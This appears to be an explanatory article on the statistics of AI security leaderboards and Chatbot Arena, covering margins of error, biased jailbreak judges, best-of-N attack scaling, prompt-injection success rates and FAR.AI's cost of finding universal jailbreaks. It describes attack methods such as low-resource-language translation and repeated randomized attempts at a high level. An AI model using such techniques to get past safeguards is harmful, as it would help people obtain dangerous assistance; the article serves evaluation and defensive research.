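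Monitoring GPT-5 this way in early 2026 might have shown whether OpenAI changed it around the time of its February fall. But a negative result would not have ruled out a change in its safeguards. Fable 5's classifier, for example, reroutes requests about software vulnerabilities, so it should not affect the reply to "x". To detect a filter like that, a tester has to send the kind of prompt it is meant to catch, as Chen and colleagues did in 2023 when they put the same 100 sensitive questions to both versions.

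## How large a lead has to be

Scores would move a little between editions even if the models and the test stayed the same, because each score is estimated from a limited number of answers. F5 Labs called Claude Fable 5's lead in the August 2026 CASI table "thinner than it looks". The model scored 98.01, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 with 97.62 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with 97.40.

### Sampling error

Suppose that CASI were simply the percentage of prompts a model resists, and that every model faced 10,000 prompts, about as many as F5 says it adds each month. Fable 5 would have failed on 199 of them and Sonnet 5 on 238. Another 10,000 prompts of the same kind would give slightly different counts. The 95% margin on the difference between two such scores is:

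margin = 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores as proportions, and n is the number of prompts. The margin is 0.41 points, so Fable 5's lead of 0.39 is slightly too small to rule out chance. Its lead of 0.61 over Haiku 4.5 is large enough (calculated).

F5 actually weights attacks by their impact. CalypsoAI's example of two invented models implies weights of about 1.5 for plain-text successes and 0.4 for complex ones. With those weights, the margin would be 0.50 if all the successes were plain-text and 0.25 if all were complex (calculated). The margin from the simple version is therefore about the right size.

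The larger problem is that the prompts are not independent. If a model falls for one prompt built on a technique, it is more likely to fall for the next one. Survey statisticians handle this with an effective number of observations:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts per technique and ρ is the correlation between results within a technique. With 20 techniques of 500 prompts each, a correlation of only 0.018 reduces the effective sample size from 10,000 prompts to 1,000. The margin then grows to 1.3 points, and the top three models are tied (calculated). Ruby on Rails (2026), which ran each model three times on each task for its coding leaderboard, similarly tells readers to treat the results as 21 observations, not 63 independent trials.

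Giving every model the same prompts, by contrast, reduces the margin of error. If 150 prompts defeat both Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, the comparison depends only on the 49 that defeat just Fable 5 and the 88 that defeat just Sonnet 5. The margin then shrinks to 0.23 points, so the lead of 0.39 is clear (calculated). Sharing prompts also helps with the correlation, because a technique that works equally well on both models cancels out. But this calculation requires the result for each prompt, and F5 publishes only totals.

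The archive allows a rough check of these margins. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are both dated versions, and F5 Labs published scores for both in six editions.

| Edition | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 95.89 | 95.86 | Haiku, by 0.03 |
| December 2025 | 96.45 | 96.88 | Sonnet, by 0.43 |
| January 2026 | 95.75 | 97.76 | Sonnet, by 2.01 |
| March 2026 | 96.90 | 96.45 | Haiku, by 0.45 |
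| April 2026 | 98.30 | 98.43 | Sonnet, by 0.13 |
| May 2026 | 98.32 | 98.15 | Haiku, by 0.17 |

The lead switched between the two models four times. The gap between them had a standard deviation of 0.88 points, which implies a margin of about 1.7 points, or about 0.6 without January (calculated). Some of this movement comes from new attacks each month rather than sampling error. Both can affect which model will be ahead next month, so a lead of 0.39 points is little help to a buyer trying to predict that.

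### Judges that favour one model

More prompts reduce sampling error, but they don't correct a judge that marks one model's answers more harshly than another's. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show the effect with a formula. If a model's true attack success rate is α, the judge will on average report:

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

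TPR is the share of successful attacks that the judge marks as successful, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it marks as successful. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge marks 80% of answers correctly for both, but it reports a success rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This would happen if the judge had a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the second (calculated).

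At the top of the CASI table, almost every attack fails, so the judge's false alarms matter most. If a judge wrongly flagged four more answers per 1,000 from Sonnet 5 than from Fable 5, that alone would give Fable 5 a lead of 0.39 points (calculated). Running a million prompts would still leave this false lead and only measure it more precisely. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive but safe way of responding for a harmful one, and rarely made the same mistake with other models.

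Judges can give very different results on the same answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 596 answers. One judge was the HarmBench benchmark's classifier, which was trained for the task, and the others were small general-purpose models. In the table below, precision is the share of a judge's "harmful" verdicts that the humans agreed with, and recall is the share of harmful answers it caught. The last column shows the attack success rate each judge would report, calculated from its precision and recall.

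| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate reported (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |

Gao did not tune the instructions for the three general-purpose models or test a frontier model, so a publisher's judge may do much better. To correct the classifier's figure, Gao suggests multiplying it by the classifier's precision, which gives 44%, close to the human result.

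That correction would fail for a very secure model if it used the same precision. The classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless answers. If attacks on a model succeeded 2% of the time, a judge with the same error rates would flag about 18% of the answers, and only one in nine of those flags would be correct (calculated). Fable 5 scored 98, so F5's judge must wrongly flag far fewer of its harmless answers than that. Outright refusals are probably easier to classify than the answers in Gao's sample.

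The same HarmBench classifier did little better than guessing on harder answers. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for answers from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack, then tested four judges on a sample that was half harmful and half harmless. On answers to undisguised harmful requests, the classifier was right about 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

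Schwinn and colleagues labelled only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, so accuracy over a full leaderboard run should be higher. But a close ranking depends heavily on the doubtful answers, which are the ones in this sample.

### Does a different judge change the order?

Judges also disagree because they apply different criteria. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that only checks for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to one that checks whether the answer is specific and convincing. Many of the "successes" were useless. In 31 of 50 Vicuna answers they reviewed, the model had only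 translated the request back into English.

The three models ranked in the same order under all three of the study's judges, with Llama 2 the most resistant, then Qwen3, then Vicuna, but the size of the gaps varied greatly. Averaged over the eight attacks, the success rate against Qwen3 was 29 points higher than against Llama 2 with the refusal-phrase judge, 13 points higher with the stricter one and 3 points higher with a trained classifier (calculated).

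When two models score close together, their ranking may depend on which judge decides whether an attack succeeded. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B up to 1,000 times per request, making small random changes to the text. With the HarmBench classifier as judge, the attack succeeded on 92.62% of requests for GPT-4.1-mini and 97.55% for Llama. With another judge, the figures were 88.59% and 87.99%, so the two models swapped places.

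### When success rates can be compared

Even with a reliable judge, two success rates can't be compared fairly if they measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the old one. A larger sample would not make that comparison fair.

A published study reported that one attack on Llama 2 succeeded 89% of the time and a rival attack 31%, but the first attack had 392 tries per request and the second had one. If each try had an independent 1% probability of success, at least one of the 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

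The requests also have to be harmful. Another study reported high success rates for requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests in this category and judged that answering would clearly break the rules in only one case. A model that answered the others might have been behaving as intended.

Two CASI scores are easiest to compare when they come from the same edition, provided F5 gave both models the same prompts and number of chances. The attack set changes between editions, which makes comparison harder, as the common shifts of summer 2026 showed.

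### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can try again. If each try has an independent probability p of success, the chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 1%, this is about 10% after ten tries and 63% after 100.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Very strong prompt injections broke through Opus 4.5's defences 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had a 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99% (calculated). The actual rise was slower, probably because the model resists some attacks much better than others.

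Feng and colleagues use this variation to predict the effect of many attempts. They assume that each harmful request has its own probability of success, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts N, the success rate is then approximately:

success rate = 1 − C × N^(−α)

C and α are constants fitted to the data, and a larger α means the success rate rises faster. This α is different from the one in the judge formula, which is the true success rate. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted success rates after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. A rough fit of their formula to the last two Opus 4.5 figures gives an α of 0.25 and a success rate of about 79% after 1,000 attempts (calculated).

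Rankings can also depend on the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini worked better than another on the first attempt but had fallen behind by the fifteenth. Two models could switch places in the same way. Suppose attacks on Model A always succeed for 4% of requests and never for the rest, while each attempt on Model B has a 1% chance of success for any request. After one attempt, the attack success rate is 4% for A and 1% for B, so B looks safer. From the fifth attempt on, B is the weaker model, and after 100 attempts its rate is 63% while A's is still 4%.

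A single refusal can therefore be misleading. Llama 2 refused all 50 of Nguyen and colleagues' requests when they sent each one once with no jailbreak. When they sent each one 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to half of the requests, according to their stricter judge.

Attack success rates also depend on where the model is used. According to VentureBeat, a prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

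Differences in security between models can almost disappear when attackers get enough attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) tested 19 models on 44 kinds of forbidden behaviour. After roughly 10 to 100 attacks per behaviour, most models had broken the rules for nearly all 44. F5 publishes one CASI score per model, so buyers can't see how quickly a model fails under repeated attacks.

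### From scores to places

A publisher can show uncertainty in a ranking by giving each model a range of places. A model's best place is one plus the number of models clearly ahead of it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number clearly behind it. One model is clearly ahead of another when the gap between them is larger than the margin for that pair.

The table below applies this to the August 2026 top ten, sorted by score. It treats CASI as a simple percentage and ignores the benefit of shared prompts. "10+" means tenth or lower, because F5 published only a few scores below tenth place.

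| Model | CASI | Places with 10,000 independent prompts | Places with an effective 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.01 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.62 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.40 | 2–3 | 1–3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.68 | 4–5 | 4–6 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 94.65 | 4–5 | 4–6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.18 | 6 | 4–8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 92.37 | 7–8 | 6–9 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.68 | 7–8 | 6–10+ |
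| GPT-5.6 Terra | 90.56 | 9–10+ | 7–10+ |
| MiniMax M3 | 89.79 | 9–10+ | 8–10+ |

Even with the wider ranges, the top three models are clearly ahead of the rest. Among the lower-ranked models, a difference of one or two places means little.

Ten models form 45 pairs, so about two pairs would seem clearly different by chance even if all ten models were equally secure. A standard correction for this replaces 1.96 in the margin formula with 3.26. With an effective sample of 1,000 prompts, the correction widens Haiku 4.5's range to 1–5 (calculated). Judge error would widen the ranges further, but outsiders can't calculate by how much.

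Some leaderboards already publish a range for each score. In Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 40.0% of 30 coding tasks in November 2026, with a range of 24.0% to 56.0%. Overlapping ranges don't always mean that two models are tied. With 10,000 independent prompts, the ranges for Qwen3.5-397B and GPT-5.4 Mini would overlap slightly, but the 0.81-point gap between them would still be larger than the gap's margin of error, 0.72 points (calculated).

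### Clear gaps, wrong conclusions

A gap can be far too large to be due to chance and still not support a general conclusion. In October 2025, Grok 4 Fast scored ten points higher with reasoning on than off, and F5 Labs wrote that this suggested "meaningful security benefits" from reasoning. But in June 2026, it concluded that the reasoning version of a model "reliably scores worse". Its main example was Grok 4.20, which scored 9.18 with reasoning and 51.95 without.

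Sampling error doesn't explain the reversal. Even with an effective sample of 1,000 prompts, the margin of error on October's gap would be only 3.7 points (calculated), so the two versions of Grok 4 Fast probably did differ on that month's test. But a claim about reasoning in general needs results from more than one pair of models, however many prompts the testers use. F5's June claim covers every family with both versions, but its commentary gives scores for only one pair.

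Both findings could be correct for their own attack sets. Reasoning may help a model recognise some attacks but make it easier to mislead with others. xAI's models are also a poor basis for a general rule because their scores move so much. Grok 4.3's jump in August 2026 was more than five times October's gap.

Repeating a test on the same models doesn't solve this problem either. In September 2025, F5 Labs said that GPT-5's results fitted a trend of smaller models being more resistant, with Nano ahead of Mini and Mini ahead of the full-sized model. The three kept that order in every edition through January 2026. But in OpenAI's next family to appear in three sizes, the largest model came first. In May 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 95.42, its Nano version 91.49 and its Mini version 87.11.

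## Chatbot Arena: what happens when models are retired

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by which answers people prefer, not by how secure they are, but it is a useful comparison for security leaderboards because models constantly join and leave it and researchers have studied the effects closely. A visitor enters a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The organisers launched the site in 2023, later renamed it LMArena, and now call it Arena.

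### How votes become scores

A plain win rate would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that estimates every model's score at once. If models i and j have scores θᵢ and θⱼ, then:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

The difference between two models' scores is the log-odds that the higher-scoring model wins, so a lead of 1 gives it a 73% chance. The method can also compare models that were never matched directly. If A usually beats C and C usually beats B, it predicts that A would usually beat B.

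That inference can fail if people start asking different questions. In this invented example, each pair of models has 150 battles on writing questions, followed by 150 on coding questions. Model A is the best writer, B is the best coder, and C falls between them on both.

| Pair | Writing | Coding | Total if C stays | Total if C retires after writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 120–30 | 30–120 | 150–150 | 150–150 |
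| A against C | 100–50 | 50–100 | 150–150 | 100–50 |
| C against B | 100–50 | 50–100 | 150–150 | 100–50 |

If C stays, every pair ends with an even record and all three models get the same score. If C retires, A gets a higher score than B, because all of C's battles date from the period that favoured A.

The method chooses the scores at which each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. After C retires, A has 250 wins. C's score is halfway between the other two, by symmetry, so the gap g between A and B satisfies:

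300 / (1 + e^(−g)) + 150 / (1 + e^(−g/2)) = 250

The solution is about 0.27, which gives A a 57% chance of beating B (calculated). Retiring C has turned a tie between A and B into a lead for A, even though their record against each other hasn't changed.

### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say their experience of submitting models led to the study.

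**Private testing.** Some providers tested many unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names and published only one. Between January and March 2025, the researchers found 27 such versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They identified the makers by asking the models who had built them, so the counts are approximate.

Testing many versions helps a provider because every score includes some luck, so the best of several scores tends to be too high. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect, but they report inconsistent gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty versions in another.

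In a test on the real leaderboard, two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margins of error on these differences are about 30 and 34 points (calculated from the published intervals), so luck could easily explain the first gap but not the second.

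Arena chooses how often each model appears, and the rates are unequal. The highest daily rate for any model from Google or OpenAI was 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. Models that appear more often get more precise scores, and their makers get more of the users' prompts. These prompts are useful for future tests because some are repeated. For example, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

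Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts. The copy trained without Arena data beat Llama 3.1 8B 23.5% of the time. The copy whose training mix was 70% Arena data won 49.9% of the time.

The researchers found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, with no announcement. Arena's public code listed only 47 models as retired. Retirement was common in every group, affecting 89% of fully open-source models, 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary models.

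Meanwhile, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model retired early could have been good at these languages without gaining much in the rankings.

Singh and colleagues used two simulations to show how retiring models can affect rankings. In the first, four models were compared in 1,000 battles mostly on one task, then 1,000 mostly on another. One model beat a rival 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. Retiring that rival between the two phases changed the final ranking.

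The second simulation examined how battles link the models. If no battle connects two groups of models, or if one group wins every battle between them, the data put no limit on the gap between the groups. The simulation used seven models and 2,000 battles. It recovered the true order when any two models could meet, but put four of the models in the wrong order when the researchers restricted the pairings.

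The simulations show that retiring models can distort a ranking, but they don't show how much it distorted Arena's ranking. The researchers chose the win rates in the simulations themselves and did not show that Arena's real network had split.

### The Arena team's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed six of that paper's claims. It said the simulated 100-point gain from private testing came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the model versions differed. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink as new votes arrived. The criticism of the simulation is fair, but even 11 points could change a model's rank when four other models fit within a 17-point gap.

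The team also said that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so they were not evidence of a real difference. That is true, but a provider that tests privately can still gain by publishing whichever score happened to be higher. The software developer Simon Willison had made a similar criticism of the team's first response, which stressed that Arena publishes only the released model's score. That doesn't stop a provider from releasing whichever version scored best. In its longer reply, the team argued that helping providers find their best model is good, which is reasonable if the versions really differ in quality.

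Two of the disputed claims were about access to private testing. The team said any provider could use it, and that since January 2025 it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. It denied having an "unstated policy", arguing that LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, had published rules for anonymous testing. But the team promised to "explicitly state" that providers could test several versions, which suggests the existing rules had not made this clear.

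The fifth dispute, over how much of the leaderboard's data involves open models, is mostly about definitions. The team objected to a figure of 8.8% and put the share at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to open-weight ones, a total of 38.6% (calculated).

Finally, the team said that the training experiment did not measure performance on Chatbot Arena, because it used ArenaHard, which has an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings closely match Arena's. But that match might not hold for a model trained on Arena prompts, so the size of the gain with human voters is unknown.

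The team did not deny that it sampled models unequally, and said it showed the best models more often to improve the experience for users. It also did not dispute the retirement simulations, and it promised to mark retired models clearly.

### What Arena has changed

Arena has kept a public list of retired models since June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. In September 2025, it began labelling the scores of anonymously tested models "preliminary" until enough people had voted on the public versions. An earlier form of the rule applied only if a provider had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and it required 2,000 new votes.

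Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows providers to test several versions privately. Arena can also still retire a model because a newer one exists in the same series, or because several providers offer better and cheaper ones.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that battles against retired models still count towards the scores of the remaining models. In July 2025, Arena also began giving more weight to less frequent battles, partly because retired models can't collect new votes. According to its policy, this keeps the scores unbiased however often each model appears.

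This weighting corrects for unequal numbers of battles but not for outdated questions. It could make the problem worse. In the three-model example, giving each pair the same total weight would double the influence of C's old battles relative to those between A and B. A's estimated chance of beating B would rise from 57% to 61% (calculated).

Arena does sometimes discard old votes. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena gives no reason, but the model returned with its new safety classifier that day.

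### How few votes decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for small sets of votes that determine which model ranks first. In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two made the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, swap places. In both votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below fortieth.

Such upsets matter because a vote affects the scores more when its result is more surprising. If a model has a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent, a loss lowers its score about 19 times as much as a win raises it (calculated). Huang and colleagues estimated each vote's influence, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking to confirm that it changed.

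MT-bench, a smaller comparison with expert voters, was much more stable. Changing its top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the voters' expertise and the carefully designed questions may explain this. But MT-bench also compares only six models, so the gap between its top two may just be larger.

These results describe the worst case, in which someone picks the most influential votes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* that random changes to up to 30 votes barely affected the overall order. They also tested a stricter standard, which required two neighbouring models to swap places and end up with margins of error that didn't overlap. Meeting this standard took 13 times as many changes on average.

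The swap between the two GPT-4 versions therefore mostly shows that they were almost tied. LMArena now publishes a range of possible places beside each rank, which makes such ties visible. It used to show only the best place in the range, which favoured new models because they had few votes and wide margins of error.

### Deleting a model's battles

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also removed one model and all its battles from each dataset, choosing the model that their method predicted would affect the order most.

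| Dataset | Battles removed | Models that moved | Largest move (places) | Changes to the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 6.2% | 28 | 10 | 5 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 6.2% | 25 | 5 | 4 |
| WebDev Arena (web design) | 23.2% | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Vision Arena (images) | 14.1% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| MT-bench | 30.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first dataset, 28 of the 63 remaining models changed places, but only about 1.5% of pairs swapped order (calculated from the 0.03 fall in Kendall's tau). Many of the models that moved probably already had scores close to their neighbours'.

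Arena avoids this kind of disruption by keeping retired models' battles, but it then relies on answers to old questions. Deleting C's battles in the three-model example would restore the tie between A and B. In a real ranking, it would also discard useful evidence about every model that C had faced. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that removing the most connected models caused the most disruption.

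### When retirement changes security scores

If a security leaderboard tests each model separately against the same attacks, retiring one model can't change another's score. It can only change the other models' ranks, as happens when a model disappears from the CASI table.

A leaderboard can lose this advantage if it combines ranks instead of scores. Suppose it averages each model's rank on three kinds of attack. Model P ranks first on two kinds and fourth on the third, for an average of 2.00. Model Q ranks second, second and first, for an average of 1.67, so Q leads. If the two models ranked between them on the third kind are retired, P moves up to second there. Its average becomes 1.33, and it overtakes Q even though neither model's performance has changed (calculated).

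Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, trace this weakness to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting systems. They compare a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. When a benchmark combines rankings, adding or removing a model can change the order of the others, just as an extra candidate can change who wins an election. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) also finds that methods that combine rankings are unstable when the list of models changes.

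Averaging scores avoids this problem but doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. In tests on seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings, Zhang and Hardt found that the more the tasks disagreed about which models were best, the more the final ranking shifted after changes that shouldn't affect it, such as adding weak models or making certain adjustments to how a task is measured. Adding more tasks may not help. *Position* (2026) argues that tasks in a benchmark often share data sources and design choices, so different selections of tasks can still produce different winners.

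Some security rankings use relative scores, as Arena does. In RedTeam Arena, people try to get models to produce forbidden phrases. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that it ranks models, phrases and players together. Resisting a skilled player should therefore earn a model more credit than resisting a beginner. If a model is retired, its old contests may still affect the players' estimated skill, and therefore the scores of models those players attack later.

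Attacks tuned to the models being tested, like those that CalypsoAI's agents wrote in August 2025, can have a similar effect even if the leaderboard scores each model separately. Suppose half of an attack set is tuned to Model A and half to Model B. A fails against 40% of the prompts tuned to it and 10% of the others, so its score is 75%. If the leaderboard retires B and the agents tune every prompt to A, A's score drops to 60%.

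## Cisco, RiskRubric and FAR.AI: other ways to rank model security

Three other public leaderboards also test each model separately. Cisco, the networking company, ranks models on a score that combines two kinds of test. RiskRubric gives letter grades, and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to break each model. None of the three publishers said in its launch announcement when it would remove old models.

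### Cisco: the same prompts for every newcomer

Cisco launched its LLM Security Leaderboard on 23 March 2026. Half of a model's score comes from single hostile prompts and half from conversations in which the attacker adapts to the model's replies. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley of Cisco write that they added no guardrails to the models, though some cloud providers have filters that testers can't switch off. They promised to add models as developers release them and to keep refining the method.

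The top ten changed within a week. Ortiz (2026), in *Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs*, reported that Anthropic had eight places at launch and OpenAI had two, with GPT-5.2 seventh and GPT-5 Nano ninth. By 28 March, Shvartsman, in *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard*, counted seven Claude models. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano had entered the top ten at seventh and eighth. Adding two models there would push out the previous ninth and tenth, GPT-5 Nano and a Claude model, so Anthropic could have lost a place without any Claude score changing.

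In May, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) analysed Cisco's results for 15 closed models. Each model faced 2,006 single prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks (calculated). The results for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 match, to the decimal, those Shvartsman quoted in March, so Cisco was evidently still using the March tests.

Cisco carries these scores forward, as F5 does with many in its agent table, but Cisco's are easier to defend. If Cisco gives new models the same prompts, it can compare them directly with models it tested months earlier. But a hosted model may have changed since its test, and developers of newer models have had longer to train against the techniques. Conley and Chang also warn that a rerun could change the order.

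Models often rank differently on the two halves of the score. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was the most resistant of the 15 models to attacks in conversation, 7.89% of which succeeded. But 34.05% of single-prompt attacks succeeded against it, which puts it twelfth on that half (calculated). With equal weights it scores 79.0, behind GPT-5.4's 86.3. If Cisco gave conversations two thirds of the weight, Nova 2 Lite would lead by 83.4 to 82.6 (calculated).

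Here too, the gap at the top is smaller than the margin of error. Opus 4.5 scored 93.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 92.2, but the margin of error on that difference is about 2.1 points if every attack is treated as independent (calculated). The true margin is probably wider, because each conversation contains nearly five attacks on average.

Cisco also labels its scores, from "Excellent" for 85 and above to "Poor" for below 50. GPT-5.4 is "Excellent" overall, though its conversation score of 75.3 would only be "Good". GPT-5.2, with 85.9, is 0.9 points above the "Excellent" cutoff (calculated).

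### RiskRubric: what letter grades hide

RiskRubric relies on such labels much more heavily. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, launched it in August 2025 with several AI security companies. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) reported that it covered more than 40 models at launch, "refreshed monthly". Each model faced over 1,000 prompts that test reliability and over 200 hostile ones. CIO Influence's *RiskRubric.ai Now Generally Available as the First-Ever AI Model Risk Leaderboard* put the number of models at more than 150.

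RiskRubric scores each model from 0 to 100 on six "pillars": transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. It then combines the scores into a grade from A to F. If all six count equally, a model that loses 30 points on security loses only 5 overall. RiskRubric also grades each pillar separately, so the security grade is a better starting point for a buyer who cares about security.

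When grade boundaries are fixed, a model's grade doesn't depend on which other models are in the table, so adding or retiring a model doesn't change the other grades. Grades also make readers less likely to treat a half-point lead as important.

However, grades hide many score changes and exaggerate others. The two announcements don't give the grade boundaries, but if a CASI score of at least 90 earned an A and one from 80 up to 90 earned a B, Claude Haiku 4.5 would have kept its A in June 2026 despite losing 4.69 points. Claude Opus 4.8 would have dropped to a B in July after losing only 1.95 points, from 91.62 to 89.67.

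Chance alone would move many models across a grade boundary. Suppose the security grade depended only on the share of 200 hostile prompts that a model resists, with a boundary at 90%. A model that resists 92% in the long run would still fall below the boundary in about one month in eight, and its grade would differ between successive months about a fifth of the time. For a model that resists exactly 90% in the long run, the grade would change about half the time (calculated). Publishing the score and its margin of error beside the grade would make these cases easy to spot.

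RiskRubric's reputation pillar tracks "a model's history and improvement over time", but a newly released model has no history. Sima doesn't explain how RiskRubric grades new models on this pillar, so their overall grades may rest on different evidence from those of older models.

### FAR.AI: the price of a reliable attack

FAR.AI published its leaderboard on 29 July 2026. It covers requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them in 1,500 ways. They chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker chose the other 500.

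Each combination had to pass three rounds. In the first, the researchers tried it on eight requests in each subject area and kept it if it worked on at least four. The second round used 24 new requests with the same 50% pass mark. In the third, a combination that worked on at least 75% of an area's 72 requests counted as a universal jailbreak, one an attacker could reuse for most requests in that area.

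| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert search | Average cost to find one, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that works reliably in at least one area. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* incorrectly states that it buys help in every area. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in biology for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

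Adding a fifth model could change every rank but would not change any of these prices. Prices also show how large the gap between two models is. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would be next to each other in a ranking, but one costs nearly five times as much to break as the other.

The price of breaking a model can still change when the model doesn't, because it depends partly on what the provider charges for access. FAR.AI's average price is its spending on the attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. If Google halved its prices, Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost about $139 to break, with the same safeguards (calculated). Adding 1,000 useless combinations to the random pool would roughly double the cost for both of the weaker models.

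The figure for the two strongest models is a lower bound that depends on how many combinations FAR.AI tested. If testers find no success in n tries, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. Testing twice as many combinations and still finding nothing would therefore have doubled the bound without any improvement in the models. The bound is $14,200 for every model and area with no universal jailbreak, so it can't show whether Fable 5 or Sol is harder to break. The identical figures are odd, because the formula starts from each model's own access price.

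Estimates for the weaker models also depend on the attacker's assumed strategy. Breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber area costs $24 by the simple average. A more elaborate calculation accounts for near-identical jailbreaks and the cost of confirming that one works reliably. It gives $206 if the attacker first screens combinations on a few requests, and $954 otherwise.

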